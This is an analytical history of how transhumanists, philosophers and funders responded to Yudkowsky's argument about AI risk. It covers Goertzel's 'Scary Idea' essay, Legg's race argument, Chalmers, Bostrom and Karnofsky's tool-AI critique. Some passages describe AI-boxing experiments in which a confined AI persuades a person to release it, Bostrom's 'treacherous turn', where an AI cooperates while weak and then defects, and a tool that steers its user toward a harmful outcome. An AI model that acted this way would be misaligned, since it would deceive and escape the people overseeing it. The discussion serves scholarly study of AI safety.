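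Readers disagreed about what to conclude. One objected to listing the prediction of sudden jumps beside two plain errors, because many people working on AI safety still thought it might come true. The same reader would have criticized Hanson more for his side of that dispute, and credited both men with seeing the importance of AI so early. Others wanted to separate the question of whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from the question of whether anyone should adopt his probabilities. Someone who finds him overconfident can give him less attention, or can lower his probabilities and still take his reasons seriously. If he put the chance of disaster at 90 per cent and the right figure were 45 per cent, his error would be large, but the risk would still justify drastic action.

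After the discussion of his post *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. He stood by other parts of the post, and he had held from the start that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention.

Yudkowsky presented his mistaken early predictions as proof that an intelligent, well-meaning person can be badly wrong about AI without realizing it. They are good evidence of that, but equally good evidence that he could be wrong in the same way again. His record matters least for arguments that a reader can check, such as the sum in *k*, and most for claims that depend on his judgement of other people, which include nearly everything he wrote about status and about what researchers feel.

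### What would count as evidence

Each of the five claims would be easier to assess if people said beforehand what they expected to find.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The literature neglected the danger | A search of AI journals and proceedings up to 2006 turns up almost nothing | The search turns up technical papers that analyse the danger and give reasons to dismiss it |
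| People too easily believe they understand AI | Builders' written predictions about a new system fail far more often than they expected | The predictions come true about as often as they expected |
| Researchers imagine a human-like machine | In neutrally worded stories, AI researchers credit a machine with human motives that the stories do not mention | They make no more of these errors than errors about ordinary facts |
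| Admitting unreadiness costs status | Researchers who stop to work on safety lose funding, staff or invitations | They keep them, or gain more |
| One's own disaster feels unreal | Researchers rate their own project much safer than a rival's that takes the same precautions | They rate the two alike, and delay their own work at real cost when a test goes badly |

All five could be true and researchers might still have judged the danger correctly. To show that they underrated it, one would have to compare their estimate with the actual risk, which nobody can measure. The closest substitute is to see whether unworried researchers change their minds after studying the argument closely. If most become more worried, they were probably calm because they hadn't looked. If most stay calm and agree on which premise is false, Yudkowsky's explanation of their attitude is unnecessary. If they stay calm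 for many incompatible reasons, the result is harder to interpret, because some of them must be wrong about why the machine is safe, even if it is.

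## Transhumanists and builders of general AI who rejected the alarm

Some people who wanted to build general AI studied Yudkowsky's argument closely and remained calm. Ben Goertzel read drafts of the work on friendly AI, was an ally of the Singularity Institute for years, and still disputed its main conclusion in 2015. Shane Legg thought the danger was real but expected Yudkowsky's response to it to fail. Both men knew the argument, so their disagreement is better evidence than the silence of researchers who had never read it.

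### The mailing lists in 2001

Yudkowsky printed two endorsements at the front of *Creating Friendly AI*. Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". K. Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, wrote that the institute had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future.

Goertzel's response to an earlier draft had been more mixed. In a January 2001 email in his online archive, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel 2001), he accepted that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy but doubted that they would stay friendly. He expected AIs to find other AIs more interesting than humans, just as most people find other people more interesting than animals or computers. He also expected them to compete for computing power and to copy themselves with changes. He had learned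 from experiments with genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary programming, that the starting point of an evolutionary process matters little. The process tends to end wherever the largest number of paths lead, much as rain that falls anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. So if more paths lead to indifference than to friendliness, AIs will eventually be indifferent to humans.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires imperfect copying, and that a friendly AI would not copy itself if it foresaw this result. Goertzel answered that an AI might be unsure whether a change would improve it, and might try the change on a copy first. He thought the first AIs able to reproduce would care about keeping their offspring friendly, but doubted that the 99th generation would, since friendliness to humans might by then be "number 5,347 on their priority list".

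This forecast was darker than Yudkowsky's own at the time, but it did not alarm Goertzel. When a correspondent told him that he was really talking about the end of the human race, he answered "Not necessarily", because other primates had survived the arrival of humans. He also thought that the things he valued most in humanity, including love and creativity, could flourish in other forms of life. The primate comparison offers little reassurance, because people have pushed many primate species close to extinction without being hostile to them. His second reason reflects a difference of values, which arguments about how AIs will behave could not settle.

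Eugene Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, thought Yudkowsky was being reckless and asked AI developers to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky replied on 30 April 2001 by comparing two hypothetical policies. The first has a 1 per cent chance of no risk at all and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk of destruction, which gives an overall risk of about 59 per cent. The second always carries a 20 per cent risk, but people who cannot tolerate any risk will prefer the first. Yudkowsky thought delay was a policy of the first kind, because it would leave AI and nanotechnology to rogue groups working in secret. His arithmetic is correct, but he chose the numbers, and someone who expected delay to lower the risk would have chosen different ones.

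The next day, Leitl described his fear. Hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote, so more and more computing power was going to waste. Someone might breed a program that used this power far better and release it onto the network, deliberately or by accident. People might soon die as a side effect of its growth. Anders Sandberg asked why software should improve suddenly. If hardware progress slowed for a while, companies would have a strong incentive to write more efficient programs, and the unused capacity would shrink gradually.

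Leitl held that any AI clever enough to be useful would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky replied that Gandhi and Martin Luther King had been uncontrollable too, and altruistic. A participant in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* objected that people disagree about which acts are friendly, and suggested calling the goal "Eliezer-Friendly". Samantha Atkins, who had criticised Yudkowsky's plans the year before, believed that valuing other minds grows out of intelligence. John Marlow answered her by asking readers to rank a bacterium, a cockroach, a mouse, a dog and a human by how much they respected each. He observed that many people draw the line for respect just below humans, and that an AI might draw it above them.

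The institute's lack of software also annoyed people. In an email to the journalist Declan McCullagh, which Leitl (2001) forwarded to the list, Yudkowsky complained that critics were angry at the institute for having no code while it was begging for money to write some. In February 2002 he protested that people were still asking the questions they had asked in 1999. A list member told him that most of them could not be bothered to fit friendly AI into their view of the world.

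Goertzel did take up the subject in his own work. In *Novamente goal system* (March 2002), he described a goal called MaximizeFriendliness for Novamente, the AI he was then designing, and said it was very close to Yudkowsky's concept. But he did not think anyone could predict on paper whether such a goal would last. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted that May, Goertzel compared the debate with early reasoning about the weather, which had seemed sound until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. In *Ben's "Thoughts on AI Morality"*, Yudkowsky saw "no great difficulty" in keeping even a very abstract goal stable, provided the AI kept receiving feedback, if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button. Within months, Yudkowsky came to think the problem was far harder. Goertzel continued to doubt that anyone could make such predictions, and he later used this argument against forecasts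 of doom as well as promises of safety.

### Goertzel's essay on the "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI from Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. After a change of leadership, the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and he gave up the title but remained an adviser.

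In 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post about OpenCog, his AI project at the time. Many supporters of the Singularity Institute commented that building a general AI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped the project would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being completely sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that October in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies posted on its website.

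Goertzel defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress towards advanced general AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The word "involuntary" matters because he hoped to become something more than human himself, and wanted others to be free to do so or to refuse. He agreed that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but disagreed that this was "highly likely".

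Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the idea, so he put one together himself from four premises.

| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | His answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings |
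| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would soon drift into disregarding them | Doubtful, because human values have changed throughout history and take many forms |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people could not stop it | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that level will be fairly gradual |
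| A hard takeoff from an AI without a provably friendly design would very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown, and something that experiments with early AIs will help to settle |

He said the conclusion made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. His answer to the second premise is the weakest of the four. Values have varied widely across societies, but all the people who held them were human and shared most of their motives, so this variation cannot show how much of a value system an AI could get wrong without disaster. His answer to the third premise supports most of the rest because it provides time to learn.

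Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AI. He argued that a mathematical proof applies to the world only through assumptions, including assumptions about physics, which scientists sometimes revise. As an example, he said no proof could rule out an alien race waiting to eat humans once they reach an IQ of 333. He also thought that "friendliness" was too vague and changeable to define precisely enough for a proof, and that people understand their values largely through experience they cannot put into words. He called coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "incredibly infeasible", though a great science-fiction notion. He suspected that any system with high general intelligence and limited computing power must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its goals, and considered it closer to friendly AI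 than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

Yudkowsky had conceded part of this, since he held that a proof could show that an AI would keep its goal but not that the goal was good. Goertzel's doubts are a reason to question the institute's method, but they are not evidence that an AI without such a proof would be safe. If proof is impossible and the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believed, it would be sensible not to build general AI at all.

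Goertzel proposed instead that AI research proceed as other sciences do. Researchers would build early general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, assistants for scientists, or robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. They would use the results to develop a theory of how intelligence and ethics interact. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. Goertzel believed that most AI researchers implicitly agreed with something like this. Reason magazine (2007) lends that some support, reporting that most of the AI builders at a Singularity Summit rejected a purely top-down approach in which programmers specify every detail.

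The plan works only if early systems stay weak enough to study and their behaviour helps predict that of stronger ones, and Yudkowsky denied both. Goertzel was more worried that malicious people would take the early systems and use them for destruction. He also objected to delay because people die every day of diseases that an advanced AI might cure. He answered the comment about the Holocaust by saying that anyone who avoided building beneficial AI was "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had made the same kind of argument for haste in 2000. AI companies have since built systems first and studied their behaviour by experiment, as Goertzel proposed, but humanity has no institution for making the joint decision he proposed as the last step.

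### The replies on LessWrong

LessWrong readers discussed the essay in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One wrote that companies that seek money without creating value, and political parties that care more about campaign funds than about issues, were insane optimisers already on the loose. The reader asked how people would restrain something cleverer than themselves if they could not stop these. Another pointed out that people are nevertheless better off than they were a century ago.

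Most of the argument concerned Goertzel's hope that intelligence might bring empathy. A defender of that hope argued that a truly intelligent AI would have empathy, because without it the AI would miss the gains from endless cooperation with humans. Another reader asked how much empathy the defender felt for an *E. coli* bacterium. The defender answered "zero", saying that nobody can cooperate with one. That answer undermines the defender's argument, because humans might have as little to offer a superintelligence.

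Someone then raised comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on friendly AI, replied that the principle compares trading with people to ignoring them, and leaves out the option of converting them into something else. Suppose an AI could get 10 units of useful work by trading with a person, or 1,000 from a machine that used the person's food and land. An AI that cared only about output would build the machine. Comparative advantage would therefore protect people only if the AI had some other reason not to take the resources they live on.

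Goertzel had also claimed that most knowledgeable futurists familiar with the institute's views rejected the Scary Idea, and named Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil. Hanson soon confirmed in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* that he too was "not big on friendly AI", though for his own reasons. Readers on LessWrong challenged the claim about Bostrom and asked for a reference. One cited a paper in which Bostrom urged caution about advanced AI. Another replied that Goertzel urged caution too. The paper left open what this reader considered the real question, whether Bostrom thought projects like OpenCog would probably end the human race unless a theory of friendliness came first.

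### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director after the essay appeared. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012) records his email debate with Goertzel from January to March 2012. Goertzel stood by his essay and described the exchange that had frustrated him most. In 2010 Anna Salamon of the institute told a class he was teaching at Rutgers University that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly. He objected that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like way of thinking, and raise it carefully among people. By his account, she fell back on saying that there was at least some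 risk and it was better to be safe than sorry.

He reported having much the same argument with several others at the institute, including Yudkowsky. He asked the institute to do one of three things in public: repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit it was an intuition. He would accept an argument in the style of Chalmers's paper on the Singularity. Muehlhauser said he had the same complaint. He stated publicly that the idea was common at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the arguments and write up those for whatever he then believed.

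Muehlhauser's admission was a real but limited success for Goertzel. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter does contain an argument that can be broken into premises. One commenter on the dialogue did this in a few lines, including the step that an AI would make its goals permanent once it understood its own design. The summary is clear enough to criticise, but it doesn't offer the evidence Goertzel had asked for about how likely any step is.

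They also disagreed about goals. Muehlhauser imagined a superintelligence whose goal was to give every molecule the shape of Mickey Mouse, and thought it would have no reason to change that goal. Goertzel called the goal "stupid" and doubted that such a system was possible. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligence would also depend on processes that no explicit goal controls, and its goals would drift as it interacted with the world. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for its view either. Some readers thought worse of his judgement because he described the goal as out of harmony with the Cosmos and believed in extrasensory perception.

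Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's list of drives, saying it rested on evolution and would hold only if separate AIs competed for resources. That does not answer Omohundro's example of the chess robot, which has no rivals. Goertzel's better objection is that real AIs may not pursue a single goal as the robot does.

One reader of the dialogue suggested that the two sides had different machines in mind. The institute's supporters pictured a formal program pursuing a fixed goal, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person, which would learn values by living among people. Each side's conclusion is fairly reasonable for the machine it pictured. Neither side pictured a neural network trained on a huge amount of human writing.

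Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop his work if anyone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky's rule since 2002 had been not to proceed until he knew it was safe. When nobody can estimate the danger, only Goertzel's rule permits building, so the two could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about what to do. Yudkowsky's rule seems better for a step that nobody could undo, but one person following it alone will not stop others from taking that step.

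### Goertzel in 2015 and since

In *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) broke the position shared by Bostrom and Yudkowsky into six claims. He tended to agree with the first four: superintelligence is possible, self-improving machines are a likely route to it, people will find its course hard to predict, and an AI free to modify itself will probably stop pursuing its original goals. He partly agreed with the fifth, that such an AI would end up with goals that have little in common with human values. He did not accept the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race.

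By now Goertzel no longer counted Bostrom as an ally. He described Bostrom's book as a more rigorous and sober version of the Scary Idea, and thought that Yudkowsky had already stated nearly all its main ideas. He objected that the book moved from showing that something was possible to treating it as probable. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Goertzel replied that, in principle, the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken devoted to Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about it. He wanted to know which goals highly intelligent machines would actually have if people had designed and taught them.

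He also thought it presumptuous to expect superintelligences to care about survival and resources, and compared this to a dog assuming that super-dogs would live for sex, meat and running in fields. If AIs did compete, he expected the winners to be those that created the most powerful successors without trying to preserve themselves or their goals. He suggested experiments on weak AIs to find out when a system that seems cooperative turns on its makers, and whether a good relationship with them makes this less likely.

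His fourth concession damages his own plan, because if an AI that can modify itself will probably abandon its original goals, raising it kindly will not keep it kind. Goertzel's remaining protection is that an AI indifferent to people may leave them alone, perhaps by moving to some "alternative playground" that humans cannot detect. He conceded that nobody can know this. He correctly concluded that uncertainty does not justify assigning a high probability to disaster, but it does not justify assigning a low one either.

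Goertzel still rejected the alarm in 2025, when he answered Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with an essay called *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*.

### Legg and the problem of being first

Legg's objection was different, because it would hold even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger. In his 2008 comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he argued that the institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Some other group would probably finish first, so a theory of friendliness would be of no use to people who were already dead. Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because that was probably the one that would matter.

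Nesov replied that speed is worthless without a design that leads to a good outcome. He compared the problem to guessing a key 150 bits long. Someone who has found 100 bits gains nothing by finding ten more at the last minute, because the key works only when all 150 are right. He would use a plan with a 1 per cent chance of success if disaster were otherwise almost certain. But its author would have to know that the chance was real, and Nesov thought that anyone who understood the problem well enough to know that could probably do much better.

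Some invented numbers show where the two men differ. Suppose a careful group that hurries has a 50 per cent chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent chance that its AI is safe, while its rivals' AIs have a 1 per cent chance of being safe. The overall chance of a good outcome is

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.01 = 5.5 per cent.

If the group takes its time, its AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, but the group has only a 5 per cent chance of being first:

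0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 5.5 per cent.

The policies come out equal. But if safety works like Nesov's key, partial work adds nothing, so the hurried group's AI is no safer than anyone else's. Hurrying then gives 1 per cent, while patience still gives about 5.5 per cent. Legg's advice is therefore best if each precaution makes an AI somewhat safer, and Nesov's if only a complete solution helps.

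Yudkowsky agreed with Nesov. Legg had divided Yudkowsky's plan into two stages, first a theory of friendliness and then a powerful AI. Yudkowsky rejected this division too, writing that "do the right thing" is not a module but the AI itself. Other commenters hoped that one group would finish a theory of friendliness just as another finished a powerful AI, so that they might combine the two. Goertzel thought that if a practical project such as his own made the breakthrough, people like Yudkowsky would be very well placed to advise on the next steps.

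In 2015 Goertzel observed that the institute had hired excellent young mathematicians, but that their theorems had no practical implications yet. Legg's forecast about the order of events has held up well. Companies, including DeepMind, which he co-founded, have built powerful general-purpose systems without a complete theory of friendliness. His remedy is adequate only if partial precautions work, and it is still unclear from this history whether they do.

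### Kurzweil and Wang

Ray Kurzweil was less dismissive of the danger than Goertzel's list suggests. His website carried the institute's introduction to friendly AI in 2001, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he conceded that no purely technical defence would work against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence can get round the defences of a lesser one. He was optimistic because he expected people to merge with their machines, so that AI would develop from within human society and reflect its values. According to Goertzel, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, a longer gap than either Goertzel or Bostrom expected. Kurzweil's optimism depends on that gap, which would give people time to develop the means of merging before AI far surpassed them.

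Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who had worked with Goertzel at Webmind, discussed the risk with Muehlhauser in the spring of 2012. Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a system derives new goals from experience, and these can become independent of the goals its designers gave it. He therefore expected an AI's education to shape its morality more than its initial design. He also thought researchers knew too little about general AI to draw firm conclusions about safety or to justify slowing their work. Yudkowsky could accept Wang's account of how goals change and treat it as a reason for alarm, since a good education does not guarantee good behaviour in a mind unlike a human one.

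### What both sides accepted

Goertzel and the institute agreed on a great deal. Muehlhauser began his dialogue with Goertzel by listing views he thought they shared, and Goertzel did not dispute any of them. On this account, general AI was likely within the century and would completely transform the world, whether its takeoff was slow or hard. It could destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and a good result would require careful effort. People were also unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

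In 2015 Goertzel sided with Yudkowsky against most of the AI profession. He thought Yudkowsky was right that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. He would have bet that a large share of AI professors at leading universities, perhaps a majority, considered the Singularity far off, and he believed they overlooked how suddenly a breakthrough can change a field. Legg thought a superintelligence whose makers had ignored safety would almost certainly kill everyone.

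## How philosophers, funders and social critics received the argument

Journalists were among the first outside the transhumanist lists to describe Yudkowsky's work, but they were more curious about him than about his premises. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, McCullagh (2001) wrote on Wired's website that Yudkowsky, then 21, had devoted his young life to "an undeniably unusual pursuit". On the Extropians list the same day, Yudkowsky complained that he had finally persuaded the transhumanists he was "for real" and now faced the same incredulity from everyone else. Eugene Leitl replied that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not, and that nothing convinces better than "a killer demo". Another list member, who had once offered to help with the programming, agreed. But if Yudkowsky was right, a convincing demonstration of the danger would come too late to be useful.

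The science writer John Horgan first interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, for an online video series. The interview went badly because Horgan assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. By their second interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, for Scientific American in 2016, Horgan had learned how much Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed. Yudkowsky did not expect people to merge with machines, and thought nobody could predict the date of AI from trends in computer hardware. Horgan liked him, but still introduced him as one of the "smart people who believe things I find preposterous", beside a geneticist who believes in the resurrection of Jesus.

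### Chalmers puts the argument in numbered premises

Philosophers took more interest after David Chalmers, a philosopher already well known for his work on consciousness, restated the case. The organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit had invited him to speak, and the invitation led to his paper on the Singularity, which appeared the next year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

Chalmers quoted Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation about computers that speed up their own design, noting that Yudkowsky had since marked the essay containing it obsolete. He referred readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for a far more extensive treatment than his own of how to give an AI good values. He also cited Yudkowsky's "AI-boxing" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. He agreed that an AI could be fatal to humans without being hostile to them. If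 it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he wrote, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

Chalmers recast the argument as a series of steps and made its claims more modest. In his fuller version, human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI beyond the human level within decades of that, and superintelligence within decades more. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, or active efforts to prevent them. He thought human-level AI only somewhat more likely than not by 2100, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted in a 1996 essay that a Singularity would occur by 2021.

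Chalmers also identified the assumption on which the argument most depends. He called it the proportionality thesis, and it holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. If the first improvement makes a machine 10 per cent more intelligent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Chalmers found the thesis somewhat plausible because small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Turing, who helped to create the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing also had colleagues, funding and a century of mathematics to build on, so the example is weak evidence about the effect of ability alone.

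Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers showed that the argument doesn't require it to be one. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build systems with more of that same ability. Whether other abilities, such as skill in science or in war, would grow along with it is a separate question about how they are correlated. This improves on Yudkowsky's scale from the village idiot to Einstein, because a sceptic can see which correlations to look for.

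Chalmers contrasted David Hume's and Immanuel Kant's views on values. Hume held that a perfectly rational being could want anything. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, superintelligent machines might be "supermoral". Yudkowsky had believed something very similar in 1996 and later considered it his worst mistake. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but did not rule out Kant's.

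Chalmers doubted Yudkowsky's remedy. He called a provably friendly AI "a sort of ideal" and thought it optimistic to expect anyone to reach superintelligence that way. He preferred to start with AI based on human brains if possible, proceed slowly, and keep early systems inside simulated worlds with as little information about humans as possible. He conceded that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape. Yudkowsky took that as a reason not to rely on confinement, but Chalmers thought confinement would still give people useful time to study weaker systems.

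In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper. Yudkowsky's chapter had never received a comparable response. Chalmers's academic position, reputation and publication in a journal helped, but so did the form of his argument, which let opponents say which premise they rejected and why. He also asked people to accept less, since he left open whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad and asked only that they take the possibility seriously.

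### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) reached conclusions closer to Yudkowsky's. Bostrom had been arguing with him since the 1990s and used much of his material, including the seed AI, the tiny distance in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein, and the machine that satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its makers would hate. He treated coherent extrapolated volition as one serious candidate for what a superintelligence should aim at. He also drew on Omohundro's list of drives.

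Bostrom gave these ideas names that academics could cite. He called the independence of intelligence and goals the "orthogonality thesis", and used "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that cooperated while weak becomes strong and stops cooperating. He examined several routes to superintelligence, including copying a human brain into a computer, and did not insist on an AI that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky had offered a particular design in 2001, while Bostrom compared many ways of limiting what an AI can do or shaping its goals, and explained how each might fail.

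He restated the question of speed as a simple ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how hard it is to improve. Suppose the system supplies its own design effort, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence *I*. Then

rate of growth = *cI* / *R*,

where *c* is a constant and *R* is the recalcitrance. If *R* stays the same, *I* doubles again and again at regular intervals of about 0.69 × *R*/*c*. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence only grows by the same amount each year. The formula does not reveal which will happen, and nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance for a machine that does not exist. But it separates the two things people were disagreeing about, which Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile had folded into the single number *k*.

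Goertzel found little new in Bostrom's book, but it reached people whom Yudkowsky had not. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion about existential risk from AI. They also contrast Bostrom, who thought the transformation likely if technical progress continued and superintelligence was feasible, with writers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who thought it inevitable.

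Status may have mattered as much as Yudkowsky said, since much the same argument fared much better when Bostrom, an Oxford professor, made it. But Bostrom also wrote more carefully, and his timing was better. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods at recognising images in 2012, and a book about very capable machines seemed less fanciful in 2014 than a chapter had in 2008.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

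Donors deciding whether to fund Yudkowsky's work had to judge his institute as well as the risk. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, in 2007 and met supporters of the institute that year. By 2010 he thought the risks of AI were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion" (GiveWell 2010), but he did not think the institute was a good use of donors' money. The next year he debated the question with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute. The transcript (GiveWell 2011) includes a remark by Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!"

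Karnofsky published his full case on LessWrong in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He began by imagining that the institute had built a superintelligence, that it had a formal argument that the machine's goal was friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the argument. If the institute then switched the machine on, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine's picture of the world might contain a flaw that only showed later, and by the institute's own reasoning a small error would be enough to cause disaster. He thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them.

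This objection to Yudkowsky's solution relies on his own view of the danger. If very few possible goals are good, a team that feels sure it has given its AI a good one should still expect to be wrong.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out, whereas a tool makes the same calculation and displays the result for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but it does not drive the car and has no goal that deceiving the driver would serve. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily do so, and that general AI probably could too. A very capable tool might even help researchers solve the problem of friendliness, which would make everything the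 institute had written about it obsolete.

Karnofsky also found the institute's picture of the future too specific. The institute assumed a sudden jump to general intelligence, but narrow programs might first change the world so much that earlier theories no longer applied. He added that programmers often cannot separate a program's intelligence from its usefulness. As far as he could tell, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, could judge its intelligence only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant.

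Karnofsky's other criticisms were of the institute itself. He saw few achievements and no clear measures of success, and he thought the staff believed in their own superior rationality though nothing they had done seemed to justify it. The institute's best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Kurzweil, did not appear to share its views. Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it too. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was one of the people who commented on a draft of the critique.

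Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, conceded much of this. He said that when he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He had found solutions to many of its problems in a beginner's guide to running a non-profit. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had the ability to run the organisation. One reader concluded that if the institute had ignored the basic books on management, it might also have ignored the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. That is a fair reason for caution, though poor accounting is weak evidence about whether an argument is sound.

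### Would a tool be safer?

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, addressed only the second objection. He argued that a tool sounds safe because people describe it in ordinary English, which hides most of the work needed to build it. Google Maps can score every road because it has a map and a simple measure of distance. A machine that planned how to cure a disease would need a model of the whole world, an understanding of what the user wanted, a way to search an enormous number of plans, and a way to explain the result. Each of these could go wrong, as it could in an agent.

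Explaining a machine's recommendation is harder than it looks. The true explanation for why Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine recommends a strand of DNA that will produce a cure for cancer, the user may have no way to check it. The programmers could tell the machine to choose only plans that people will understand, but then it has to predict and influence what people think. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain and very near, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

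He also denied that most software only gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and share-trading programs act faster than a person can read a suggestion. In the comments on Karnofsky's critique, a systems administrator agreed, drawing on daily work, that once a script reliably gives the right answer, its author lets it act without confirmation, because confirming each action is tiresome.

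Yudkowsky's example of the patient does not fully answer Karnofsky's proposal. Karnofsky's tool ranks plans and reports the ranking, without choosing its words for their effect on the reader. The example shows how a tool could become dangerous when its makers try to improve its explanations. Yudkowsky held that making a tool safe required much the same skills as making an agent safe, and that the idea was not obvious enough to make it negligent not to discuss it. He did not claim that tools were no safer. The administrator's point has held up better than either man's theory. Companies built chatbots that answered questions and soon turned them into agents that write and run programs, because customers wanted the work done for them.

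### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky later changed his view of the risk almost completely. He explained why in 2016, most fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. (Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.) In 2012 he had relied heavily on the fact that few people with relevant expertise supported the institute. He inferred that experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to state, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

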